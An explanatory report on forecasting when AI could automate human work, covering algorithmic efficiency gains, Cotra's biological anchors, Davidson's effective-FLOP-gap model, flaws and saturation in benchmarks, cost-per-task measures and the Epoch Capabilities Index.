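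A second gain came from dividing training compute better between parameters and data. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to put most of any extra compute into more parameters. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and data should grow in equal proportion, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained to test it. This gain also grows with scale, and it makes little difference to small training runs.

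Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated these results to a typical notable model of 2023, trained with about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They estimated that the switch to transformers improved efficiency 352x, Chinchilla scaling 3.7x and everything else 2.6x. These multiply to about 3,360x, or 2.1x a year. An earlier version of the paper accounted for 6,930x, the figure also given in their ICML conference abstract. In both versions, the two changes that depend on scale, transformers and Chinchilla scaling, make up nearly 90% of the gain in logarithmic terms.

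The exact total means little because it depends on a long extrapolation. Ho observes that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. Making the gap between the two exponents 25% larger or smaller puts the total anywhere from 485x to 35,860x, even when the curves stay fixed to a measured result. The finding that the transformer's advantage grows with compute is more reliable, because the experiments showed it directly at small scale.

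Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses earlier figures from Gundlach and colleagues' paper to estimate that efficiency would have risen 155-fold between 2017 and 2025 if training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP, compared with 21,400-fold with the growth that took place. The doubling time would have been about 13 months instead of seven. Forethought also thinks the paper may understate the role of scale, because it assumed a constant 2x gain from mixtures of experts, while two other studies found gains that grow with compute, one reaching 7x at 10²² FLOP and the other 20x at 10²⁰.

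### The choice of reference method

When efficiency gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers use as a baseline. Suppose developers spend several years training ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers and invent nothing new. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that efficiency would appear to rise by about 63% a year compared with an LSTM, because the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Compared with an ordinary transformer, the advantage would stay at 2x, so measured efficiency would not rise.

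Forecasts of effective compute can be too high when growth in training compute slows, because some efficiency gains may depend on larger training runs. If training compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. A forecaster who expects compute growth to slow to twofold might predict sixfold growth in effective compute. But if part of the threefold gain came from larger training runs, efficiency growth would slow too, and the forecast would be too high. An effective-compute figure is also ambiguous unless its author names the reference method and the scale.

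A related mistake is to count the same improvement twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a company that buys more chips and sees utilisation drop from 60% to 40% because the chips wait for one another. If its engineers get utilisation back to 60%, they may call this a 1.5x efficiency gain. A forecaster who has already counted the new chips at 60% utilisation should not also multiply by 1.5.

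### How much comes from better data

In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues that "algorithmic progress" is a misleading name for these gains because most of them come from better data. His main example is Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's much older Llama 2 but gets far better results. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was given large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions that resemble the tests. Millidge writes from experience and admits that he has no detailed evidence. He proposes testing the claim by training old and new designs on old and new data with the same compute.

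In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025. They trained small models on combinations of the two and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, switching from the oldest data to the newest multiplied effective compute by 12, and switching from the oldest recipe to the newest multiplied it by 3.7.

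Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on model design hardly mattered. Many design changes made large training runs possible by preventing instability or saving memory, and an experiment with small models doesn't measure this benefit. Careful selection of data may also matter less for large models, which can absorb more text of mixed quality. The choice of tests probably affects the result as well. The benchmarks are mostly multiple-choice questions in English, and different data might lead to better results on a coding test.

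Patel and Han's result is compatible with *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, because Gundlach and colleagues did not vary the data. They measured loss on a fixed collection of text, whereas Patel and Han measured answers to questions. Ho thinks scale and data both contribute. Capabilities kept improving in the year before his essay even though training compute grew little. Better data explains this more easily than gains that require larger runs.

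How much a gain helps with paid work may depend on whether it comes from data or design. A more efficient network should help with many kinds of task. Data that doctors write for an AI company may make its model much better at medical questions without helping much with a paralegal's work. Millidge expects that Llama 2 still knows more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, which no popular benchmark covers. A gain measured on tests may therefore be much larger than the gain on work for which nobody has prepared data.

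### Whether gains multiply

Estimates of effective compute multiply efficiency gains from different years together, which exaggerates long-run progress if the gains apply to different things. A clinic that doubles its capacity for X-rays one year, blood tests the next and vaccinations the third has not increased its overall capacity eightfold. Some gains in AI may be similar. A way of selecting data that helps small models may be useless for large ones, and a trick that raised scores on a 2022 test may have no effect on the tasks people care about in 2026.

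The usual reply is that the most important improvements last. Developers still use transformers, and the Chinchilla scaling results remained useful for more than a year.

The experiments suggest that efficiency gains accumulate, but to less than their product. The separate gains from the components that Gundlach and colleagues tested multiply to 21.7x, but the components together gave only 7.9x. Older parts may do especially badly in a modern network that wasn't designed for them, which would make each replacement look more valuable than it was. In Patel and Han's experiment, gains of 12x and 3.7x would multiply to 44x, but the newest recipe and data together improved on the oldest by 1.57x a year, or about 15x over the six years. A forecaster who multiplies the efficiency gains that a developer announces separately is therefore likely to overestimate the total.

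### Cheaper performance and new work

A large gain in efficiency may not allow AI to do any new work. nanochat, an open-source project, can train a model for $73 that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, while OpenAI spent about $43,000 to train the original in 2019. Cheaper hardware and better methods and data have cut the cost about 600-fold in seven years, but an employer who had no use for GPT-2 in 2019 would still have no use for an equally good model today.

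The same fall in cost matters a great deal once a model can do a job. If a system can write up a hospital's dictation but costs twice as much as the typists, a threefold fall in its running cost would make it cheaper than they are. The estimate from *The Price of Progress* is the most relevant here because it concerns the cost of using a model. A fall in training compute helps the hospital only if the developer passes on the saving or the new model is also cheaper to run.

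A forecaster has to look at the best models to see whether AI is becoming able to do new work. Ho and colleagues estimate that these models' scores on their capability scale rise by about 0.55 a year, and that better methods alone would add about 0.3 a year if training compute stayed constant. Methods may therefore account for roughly half of this progress, although the estimate for methods ranges from 0.1 to 0.5 and assumes that gains do not depend on scale. GPT-5 scores 2.65, against 2.09 for GPT-4.5. If GPT-5 took less compute to train, as Epoch believes, Ho and colleagues' model attributes the whole increase to better methods.

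Part of that increase comes from the extra compute GPT-5 uses while answering. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the first reasoning models improved results on difficult science and mathematics tests about as much as a tenfold increase in training compute would, but their answers cost much more to produce. So the same improvement can make new tasks feasible and delay when automating them becomes competitive. Catch-up progress then tends to bring the price down. A 60-fold yearly fall in the compute needed to match last year's models is good evidence that the work those models can do will get cheaper, but weak evidence about work that no model can do yet.

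## From effective compute to a share of human work

To forecast job automation from effective compute, a forecaster needs to know how much of it the work requires. Nobody has built a machine that can do most human work, so early forecasters estimated how many operations per second a brain performs and predicted when computers would match it. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec used this method in 1988 to predict human-level AI in 2010, then moved the date to 2040 in 1999. The method estimates only the compute needed to run a mind, and training one takes far more.

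### Biological anchors

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) with 2020 methods. TAI might raise world economic growth from about 3% a year to 30%. She based her estimates on six quantities from biology, or anchors.

The lowest anchor is a human lifetime. If a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and a person takes about 10⁹ seconds (32 years) to reach peak productivity, the total is 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by about 1,000, partly because AI models need far more data than a child does. The highest anchor is evolution, which covers the computation of all animal brains since the first neurons. Most of those animals were tiny, so she assumed 10²¹ worm-like creatures performing 10⁴ FLOP per second each over 10¹⁶ seconds, for a total of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

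The other four anchors use a formula:

training compute = F × H × D

F is the compute for one second of thinking at human speed, which Cotra put at 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten times her figure for the brain. H, the effective horizon length, is how long a model has to act before its developers can tell whether a change made it better or worse. This may be seconds or minutes for a customer service call, or years for learning a profession. Epoch AI describes H as an amount of data. D is the number of episodes of length H in training, and it grows with the number of parameters. Three of these anchors assume about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, based on scaling up existing networks. The genome anchor assumes only 7.5 × 10⁸, the number of bytes in human DNA.

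| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOP) | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Neural network, horizon of seconds to minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, horizon of hours to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, horizon of months to years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the requirement is higher than all six. The lifetime figure is 10²⁸ rather than 10²⁷ because Cotra gave little or no weight to amounts of compute that companies could already afford. She reasoned that if so little compute were enough, some company would probably have trained such a model already.

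The medians span 13 orders of magnitude, and the probabilities are Cotra's own judgement. How much this spread affects the forecast date depends on how fast effective compute grows. It would cover the whole span in 11 years if it grew 15-fold a year, but would take 23 years at the roughly 3.6-fold annual growth that her assumptions implied.

Cotra's median date was around 2050. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective, she moved it to 2040 in 2022, and the error came mostly from underestimating gains in algorithmic efficiency. She started with the rate of progress in Hernandez and Brown's study of image recognition, lowered it, and assumed gains of about 30% a year. Epoch later estimated 200% a year for language models. With this and the other corrections, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold, which compounds to a difference of about 50,000-fold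 over a decade.

Critics had attacked other parts of the model. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky distrusted the anchors and expected a new kind of AI to make the calculation irrelevant. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* replies that no such shift has occurred, and that keeping only the anchor with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast. The blogger Nostalgebraist came closer to the actual fault by arguing that a model that looks complicated could depend on one or two inputs. Cotra herself had said that she spent the least time on algorithmic progress.

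### Davidson's framework

A single threshold for transformative AI doesn't describe the progress AI makes before reaching it. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) added a lower threshold and asked how long AI would take to get from the lower threshold to the higher one.

He starts with cognitive tasks, which include any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that the brain does. Even a plumber's work includes some. He weights each task by its economic value in 2020. AI can "readily" perform a task if firms would profit from reorganising their work to use it, and could reorganise within a year if they made it a priority. This is close to competitive automation, described in the first section, and doesn't require any firm to have made the change.

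The lower threshold is AI that could readily perform 20% of these tasks, and the upper one is AI that could perform all of them. Davidson says that 20% is fairly arbitrary. He thought AI might reach 5% through one success such as driving, while at 50% it might already have transformed the economy. World output was about $100 trillion a year and roughly half of it went to workers, so 20% of their work was worth about $10 trillion a year.

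Davidson's best guess is that AI able to perform every cognitive task would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 methods, and that AI able to perform 20% of these tasks would take 10³². The ratio between these two amounts, 10,000, is the *effective FLOP gap*.

The model then has to fill in the percentages in between. Its code sets the requirement at a few fixed points and draws straight lines between them on a logarithmic scale. With the best-guess values, the points are:

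| Share of cognitive tasks | Effective compute (FLOP) | Years from the 20% threshold at 15-fold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 × 10³⁰ | 1.2 before |
| 10% | 1.4 × 10³¹ | 0.7 before |
| 20% | 10³² | 0 |
| 50% | 5.2 × 10³³ | 1.5 after |
| 100% | 10³⁶ | 3.4 after |

For 35%, which is halfway between 20% and 50%, the model takes the midpoint of the two exponents and gets 7 × 10³² FLOP.

### How long the gap takes to cross

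The crossing time at a steady rate of growth is:

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold a year, and closing a 10,000-fold gap takes log(10,000) / log(15) = 3.4 years. If efficiency instead grows sixfold a year, effective compute grows 30-fold and closing the same gap takes 2.7 years.

| Effective FLOP gap | Years at 5x compute and 3x efficiency | Years at 5x compute and 6x efficiency |
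|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.1 | 4.1 |
| 100,000,000 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

Because effective compute grows exponentially, even a large error in the estimated gap changes the time needed to close it by only a few years. A slowdown in spending could change that time as much. If training compute only doubled each year while efficiency still tripled, a 10,000-fold gap would take 5.1 years to close.

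These sums leave out the most important part of Davidson's model, the feedback from AI to research. Once AI can do some of the work of designing algorithms and chips, effective compute grows faster, and AI can then do more of that work. If AI does half of all research tasks, people can concentrate on the other half, which at least doubles research output in the model. The model makes a separate assumption about how much the unautomated tasks hold back the rest. AI also raises economic output, which pays for larger training runs.

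In Davidson's best-guess scenario, the crossing takes about 12 years without this feedback and about five with it. He then ran 10,000 simulations with varied inputs and got a median of about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5. His personal range, which allows for things the model omits, was 0.3 to 20 years.

The table's 3.4 years is close to Davidson's median of three but does not confirm it, because his median includes feedback from AI speeding up progress and the table's figure does not. His simpler calculation without feedback gave eight years, because he expected effective compute to grow only about threefold a year. Actual growth has been much faster, which is why the table's figure is so much shorter. With feedback, the crossing could come considerably sooner than 3.4 years, provided that developers can keep paying for fivefold growth in compute.

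GATE, a later model from Epoch, also includes the effect of automated research. AI Futures Project notes that GATE sets the training requirement by the same method as the biological anchors. It is therefore not an independent check on that requirement.

### The evidence for a gap of 10,000

Davidson considers anything from 10 to 100 million plausible for the gap, because the evidence is indirect and points in different directions.

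GPT-3 took about 300 times as much compute to train as GPT-2. Davidson guesses from using both that two more improvements as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might cross the gap. This suggests a gap of about 10⁵ (300 × 300 = 90,000). The estimate depends on one person's impression of how much better GPT-3 was.

Extrapolating from human brain size gives a much smaller gap. In data Davidson cites, a brain 10% larger is associated with about five extra IQ points. Extending that relationship to a brain ten times larger gives 120 extra points, which he thinks is enough to cross the gap. A model ten times larger might need 100 times the training compute, so the gap would be a factor of about 100. He calls the extrapolation heroic. It also treats intelligence as a single quantity, but AI may be far better than people at some tasks and far worse at others, so it could automate 20% of tasks long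 before the rest.

Slow feedback could make the gap larger. If AI can learn 20% of tasks from feedback that arrives within seconds but needs a month per lesson for the others, the difference in feedback time alone accounts for more than five orders of magnitude. The gap could also be smaller, because firms often find it hard to automate only part of a job. AI that is good enough to be worth adopting for 20% of tasks might then be nearly good enough for all of them.

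### Whether tasks form a single queue

Davidson's model orders tasks by training requirement, so more effective compute always adds tasks in the same order. GPT-4 and Sora are a counterexample because they do quite different work. One limitation Davidson lists is that the model leaves out data. A task with plenty of recorded examples may be automated much earlier than an equally difficult one with none.

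Cotra argued that tasks with quick feedback should take less compute to learn, which is a reason to expect AI to automate them earlier. Her examples of tasks AI could probably learn from quick feedback include telemarketing, booking appointments, writing routine code, and tying knots in a factory. But developers can collect phone transcripts and code far more easily than recordings of hands tying knots, and tying knots also requires a robot. Tasks with equally quick feedback can therefore become automatable years apart.

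Running a model with more compute can also change the order in which AI automates tasks. OpenAI found that generating 100 solutions to a mathematics problem and picking the best improved results as much as making the model 30 times larger. This works best when answers are easy to check. Davidson allows for such a trade-off, which brings his best-guess date forward by about five years, but he applies it to tasks in general.

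The interpolation also wrongly lowers the compute requirement for the easiest tasks when the requirement for the hardest tasks rises. Evidence that surgery is harder to automate than expected would make telemarketing look easier. Suppose the hardest tasks turn out to need 10³⁹ FLOP instead of 10³⁶, while the requirement for 20% of tasks stays at 10³². The code spaces the points below 20% in proportion to the gap between 20% and the hardest tasks, so the requirement for 5% of tasks falls by a factor of about 12, from 3.7 × 10³⁰ to 3.2 × 10²⁹. The model assumes that investment surges once AI can do 6% of tasks, so the surge would come about 2.5 years sooner.

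The argument for this is that tasks that turn out to be widely spread above 20% are probably widely spread below it too. That is reasonable if the new evidence concerns tasks in general, but not if it concerns only the hardest ones. If the code keeps the lower points fixed instead, the crossing in this example takes 11 years rather than the original 8.6.

### The measurement the model lacks

A forecaster could use compute to place present AI on this curve. Grok 4's training run, the largest known, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. If efficiency tripled in each of the five years since 2020, that is equivalent to 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP with 2020 methods, which is below the point where the curve rises above zero. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, it is equivalent to 3.9 × 10³⁰ FLOP, which corresponds to about 5% of tasks. Both rates are within the range of published estimates, so a forecaster can't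 tell from compute whether AI has started to cover cognitive work.

Alternatively, the share of tasks could be measured directly, though Davidson expects this to be hard. In 2023 he inferred that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks, because estimates put the AI market at $10–100 billion a year and 1% of tasks would be worth about $500 billion. But sales reflect only what customers have already bought, while his definition also counts work that firms could profitably hand over to AI within a year. If a hospital still employs typists whose work a cheaper AI system could do, that work counts under his definition but adds nothing to AI revenue.

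A later update shows how much the forecast depends on this number. In 2025 John Crox reran the model and got full automation in about 2030. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits this result to Epoch's faster growth rates, but those rates alone moved the date only from 2040 to 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's assumption that the best systems of late 2024 could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks, which cut the requirement for full automation 5,000-fold, from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP. He considered anything from 1% to 10% defensible and acknowledged that the figure was hard to ground in data.

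Two good measurements taken at different times would be much more useful than one, because forecasters could then estimate the gap from data instead of from brain sizes. On the model's curve, going from 5% to 10% of tasks takes 3.7 times as much effective compute if the gap is 10,000, and 14 times as much if it is 100 million. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, the share would double in about six months in the first case and a year in the second. The estimate would still depend on the assumed shape of the curve.

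Such a series would need a fixed list of tasks with their 2020 values, and a test of whether AI could do each one at a profit after a year of adjustment. A fixed list goes out of date, as Nilsson's would have, because new tasks appear that AI may not be able to do. A forecaster can include future tasks in the 100% requirement, but which tasks exist by then depends on when full automation arrives, which is what the model is supposed to predict.

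## Benchmark scores and combined capability indices

Benchmarks directly test whether a system can do a task, while a forecaster can only guess this from the system's training compute. If a benchmark drew its tasks at random from all paid work, graded every answer correctly, and gave the system the tools and budget an employer would, a score of 60% would mean that AI could do about 60% of that work. Real benchmarks differ from this ideal in their choice of tasks, grading and test conditions, and a high score is good evidence about work only if the differences are small.

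### Which work the tests cover

Agent benchmarks resemble office work more than most tests do, because the system has to act step by step in an environment such as a web browser or a set of files. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the American labour market. They sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks and had a language model match each one to O*NET's 23 major occupational groups and 41 work activities. Two people checked the matches for 90 tasks and agreed with the model about 90% of the time.

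The tasks are heavily concentrated in the computer and mathematical group, and most of those involve programming. Wang and colleagues say this group makes up 7.6% of US employment. *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, a summary of the study, puts it at 5.2 million people, which is closer to 3% of US workers. The 7.6% may therefore refer only to computer-based work.

The largest gap is in management. Its 11 million workers earn about $1.3 trillion a year, more than twice as much as the computing group, and Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management work as digital. Yet only 1.4% of the matched examples belong to management. Law accounts for 0.3%, although 70% of legal work is digital.

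This imbalance can badly distort an average score. Suppose a system succeeds at 90% of programming tasks and 30% of management tasks. If nine out of ten test tasks are programming, its average is 84%, but weighting the two fields by their total wages lowers the average to 48%.

Together the benchmarks cover 13 of the 23 occupational groups (56.5%), but this figure overstates their breadth. Each benchmark's coverage is also a multiple of 1/23, so a group apparently counts as covered if even one task falls within it. GDPval, a test made from paid work, has the widest coverage, with 11 groups. The tests also concentrate on two activities, getting information and working with computers, which make up 3.1% and 2.4% of employment when weighted by their importance in each occupation. Few of the test tasks involve dealing with other people, which is part of most jobs.

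Wang and colleagues think benchmark makers choose tasks for convenience, favouring those they can describe fully in writing and check automatically. The scores therefore probably overstate how well AI does other work. Reinforcement learning is easiest to use on tasks with checkable answers, so AI is likely to be better at the kind of work that benchmarks include than at the kind they omit.

Most test tasks are also small. Wang and colleagues divided agents' recorded work into steps and found that few tasks outside computing, business and office work had more than six. Success rates fell sharply as the number of steps rose, even in software engineering. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes an exception, Andon Café, a real café that an AI agent owns and operates. It tests a whole business, but results from one café may not generalize to others.

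### Faulty questions and leaked answers

SWE-bench Verified, long a standard test of programming, gives a model real problems from open-source software and runs tests on the code it writes. In February 2026 OpenAI released an audit of the 138 problems, out of 500, that models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark.

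OpenAI also found contamination: leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, but the errors don't simply cancel out, because a correct but unexpected solution may fail a faulty test that a memorized copy of the published solution passes. Rankings near the top of the scale may therefore depend more on memory than on programming skill. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

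Keeping the questions private helps but does not solve the problem. Epoch runs FrontierMath, a set of very hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Vellum points out that OpenAI paid for its development and has exclusive access to part of the set. Private questions can also contain errors, which fewer people are able to notice. In June 2026, Epoch released a new version after finding errors in 42% of FrontierMath problems.

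Developers can also raise a score without seeing any answers, by training on questions like those in the test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively than other developers. If so, benchmark scores understate how far those models are behind the best proprietary ones.

### One model with two scores

In ARC-AGI-3, a system plays simple games without instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each. People can solve nearly all of the games. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one scaffold and 99.9% with another.

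Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* attributes the difference to memory. Both tests used the same model, but the standard scaffold deletes the model's reasoning after every move so that testers can compare different companies' models on equal terms. The other scaffold let Astra keep its reasoning from one move to the next.

According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the lower score is better for comparing Astra with its rivals, whose developers cannot use the other scaffold. The higher score is more relevant to automation, because an employer would normally use the best scaffold available. A forecaster who considers only new models would miss gains from better scaffolds.

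Neither score shows that Astra can do a job. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said the result did not prove general intelligence, because the test's games are closed and follow fixed rules. A paralegal also has to deal with unclear instructions and clients who change their minds.

### Scores depend on spending

The resources a system can use are another test condition, because many systems do better when they can think for longer or try again. In a July 2026 note, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, treats a score as a function of the resources used, s(x), where x can be money, time or tokens. A published score is usually one point on this curve. For example, AlphaCode, a programming system, solved almost no problems on its first try, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million.

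People have a spending curve too, and it often has a different shape. METR believes that on most tasks today AI does better on a small budget, while people keep improving as the budget grows. With invented numbers, the two curves might look like this:

| Budget | AI's score | Human's score |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 60 | 10 |
| $100 | 70 | 50 |
| $1,000 | 75 | 90 |

A customer who needs a score of 50 can get it from AI for $10 or less, or from a person for $100. At these prices, only the person can deliver a score of 90. AI would therefore look far ahead on a test with a $10 budget but behind on one with a $1,000 budget.

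One of METR's measures comes close to the definition of competitive automation. For a required quality q, it divides the human cost by the AI cost:

relative cost = s_H⁻¹(q) / s_A⁻¹(q)

Here s_H⁻¹(q) is what a person must spend to reach quality q, and s_A⁻¹(q) is what the AI system must spend. AI is cheaper when the ratio s_H⁻¹(q)/s_A⁻¹(q) is above 1. For the hospital's typists, q is the accuracy the doctors require, and the ratio could be 20 for rough notes but below 1 for prescriptions.

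The value of a higher score also depends on the quality required. Going from 40% to 45% reliability may change little, while going from 95% to 100% could remove the need for a human checker. METR suggests counting "nines" in such cases, where 90% reliability is one nine, 99% is two, and each additional nine cuts errors tenfold.

### The price of a completed task

A price per attempt is misleading if many attempts fail. Erol and colleagues (2025), whose measure METR describes, divide the cost of an attempt by its chance of success. If an attempt costs $7 and succeeds 70% of the time, a success costs $10 on average. This assumes that retries are independent and that checking for failure costs nothing. If checking each attempt takes $5 of a worker's time, the cost of a success rises to about $17.

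Researchers and developers disagree about whether this price is falling, partly because they hold different things constant. The price of a fixed level of performance has clearly fallen. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it matched the score of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index at about 40% of the cost per task. But the price of the best available performance does not always fall. On a coding index, Astra cost $7.09 per task, about 15% more than OpenAI's previous model, and scored seven points higher. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2026 version) draws the same distinction and concludes that frontier performance still requires higher spending.

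In an older, more extreme example, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 still had the top score in August 2025 on ARC-AGI-1, an earlier test in the same series. It scored nearly 80%, but The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* notes that it cost far more to run than its competitors. GPT-5 scored 65.7% for $0.51 per task.

OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) that its new model beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. The price per token fell by only 20% for most text, so a forecaster who followed token prices would have missed most of this saving.

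OpenAI also claims a lead of 5.5 points over Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 5% of the cost, but that comparison is less reliable. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that OpenAI compared its own model at a high reasoning setting with Anthropic's at the maximum setting. The scores also cover 122 tasks for OpenAI's model but 113 for Anthropic's. Because the scoring gives partial credit, the comparison doesn't show what an employer would pay for a complete valuation.

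### How long a test stays useful

Benchmarks now saturate quickly. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The scores are not strictly comparable, because Epoch had corrected the test and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but removing seven problems cannot explain a rise of more than 90 points. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster. The best frontier model scored 0.50% when the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, and Astra scored 62.7% in September with the standard scaffold.

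Other tests have lasted longer. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, estimates that GPQA took about two years to saturate. Experts checked one another's questions for GPQA, which made it expensive. But effort doesn't guarantee that a test will last. Burnham's colleague Tom Adamczewski intended MirrorCode to be very hard. In it, AI has to rebuild existing programs without seeing their code. Models had mastered many of the tasks before he released it, including one that he guesses would take an unaided engineer several weeks.

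*A benchmark is a sensor* explains why test makers cannot easily avoid this. If all the questions are about equally hard, a test distinguishes well between models near that level but poorly between others. If the questions vary widely in difficulty, the test works over a wider range but has few questions at each level, so the results are noisy.

A saturated benchmark shows that AI can do almost everything on that test, but the test may cover only a small part of a job. For example, FrontierMath problems have definite answers that a computer can check. Mathematicians also choose which problems are worth solving, and FrontierMath's Tier 4 does not test that.

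### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines tests so that its scale can continue after any one of them saturates. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. Epoch AI's *Methodology* relates them by a curve that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

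A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the expected score changes on either side of that point.

The index can compare two models that have not taken the same test. Suppose an easy test and a hard test both have a slope of 0.1. Model B takes both, scoring 73% on the easy one and 27% on the hard one. By the formula, B is 10 points above the easy test's difficulty and 10 points below the hard test's, so the tests are 20 points apart. Model A takes only the easy test and scores 50%, and model C takes only the hard test and also scores 50%. C is therefore 20 points more capable than A.

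In practice, the slopes are also unknown and the scores conflict, so the computer looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the scores together. Ho and colleagues did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, the current version uses 41 benchmarks and gives each model a range of plausible values rather than a single estimate.

The slope helps explain why some benchmarks last longer than others. Epoch gives the example of two with the same difficulty, 145.4:

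| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take them about 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML. Steady progress on the index can therefore appear as a sudden jump on a benchmark like ARC-AGI.

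### Why scores rise together

A single index makes sense only if models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, and Epoch AI found that they do. Across fewer than 20 benchmarks, the median rank correlation was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or coding, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories.

Part of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 4 to 16, those with bigger feet are better at arithmetic because foot size and arithmetic skill both increase with age. Similarly, a model from 2019 will do worse than one from 2025 on nearly any test. Epoch warns that a wide range of release dates raises the correlations.

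Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* considers two explanations for the rest. AI may have one underlying ability, so that whatever improves it helps with everything. Or the abilities may be separate, and developers improve all of them because customers want them all. If there is one ability, progress in programming is evidence about progress in law, even if nobody tests law. If the abilities are separate, gaps in benchmark coverage matter much more, because AI may be weak wherever no developer has paid for training data.

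The benchmark data provide some evidence for separate abilities. Epoch looked for weighted combinations of benchmarks that explain as much of the variation in scores as possible. The best combination gives positive weight to every major benchmark and accounts for about half of the variation. The next combination describes models that are good at acting as agents but weaker at vision and mathematics. The models that fit best are all versions of Claude from Anthropic, which has concentrated on coding agents. Epoch calls this weak evidence because the pattern is only borderline significant.

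Evidence also suggests that skills carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Models have improved at puzzles from a game that Epoch has not disclosed and that developers probably did not train them on. On MirrorCode, models do nearly as well in rare programming languages as in common ones. But both tests have precise rules and answers that are easy to check. A better test would use an unusual kind of work that developers have ignored, though outsiders rarely know what a model was trained on.

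Models with nearly the same index value can differ greatly on one test. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, have ECI values of 161.1 and 161.6. Vellum lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5. Different test conditions may explain some of the difference, but an employer choosing between the two for unfamiliar tasks would learn little from the index.

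### A scale with no zero

No point on the ECI scale means that AI can do most jobs, and the method could not identify one. Predicted scores depend on capability and difficulty only through their difference, C − D, so adding 1,000 to every capability and difficulty does not change the predictions. Doubling all of these values and halving the slopes does not change them either. Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes absolute values as "meaningless by themselves", so these scores do not show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

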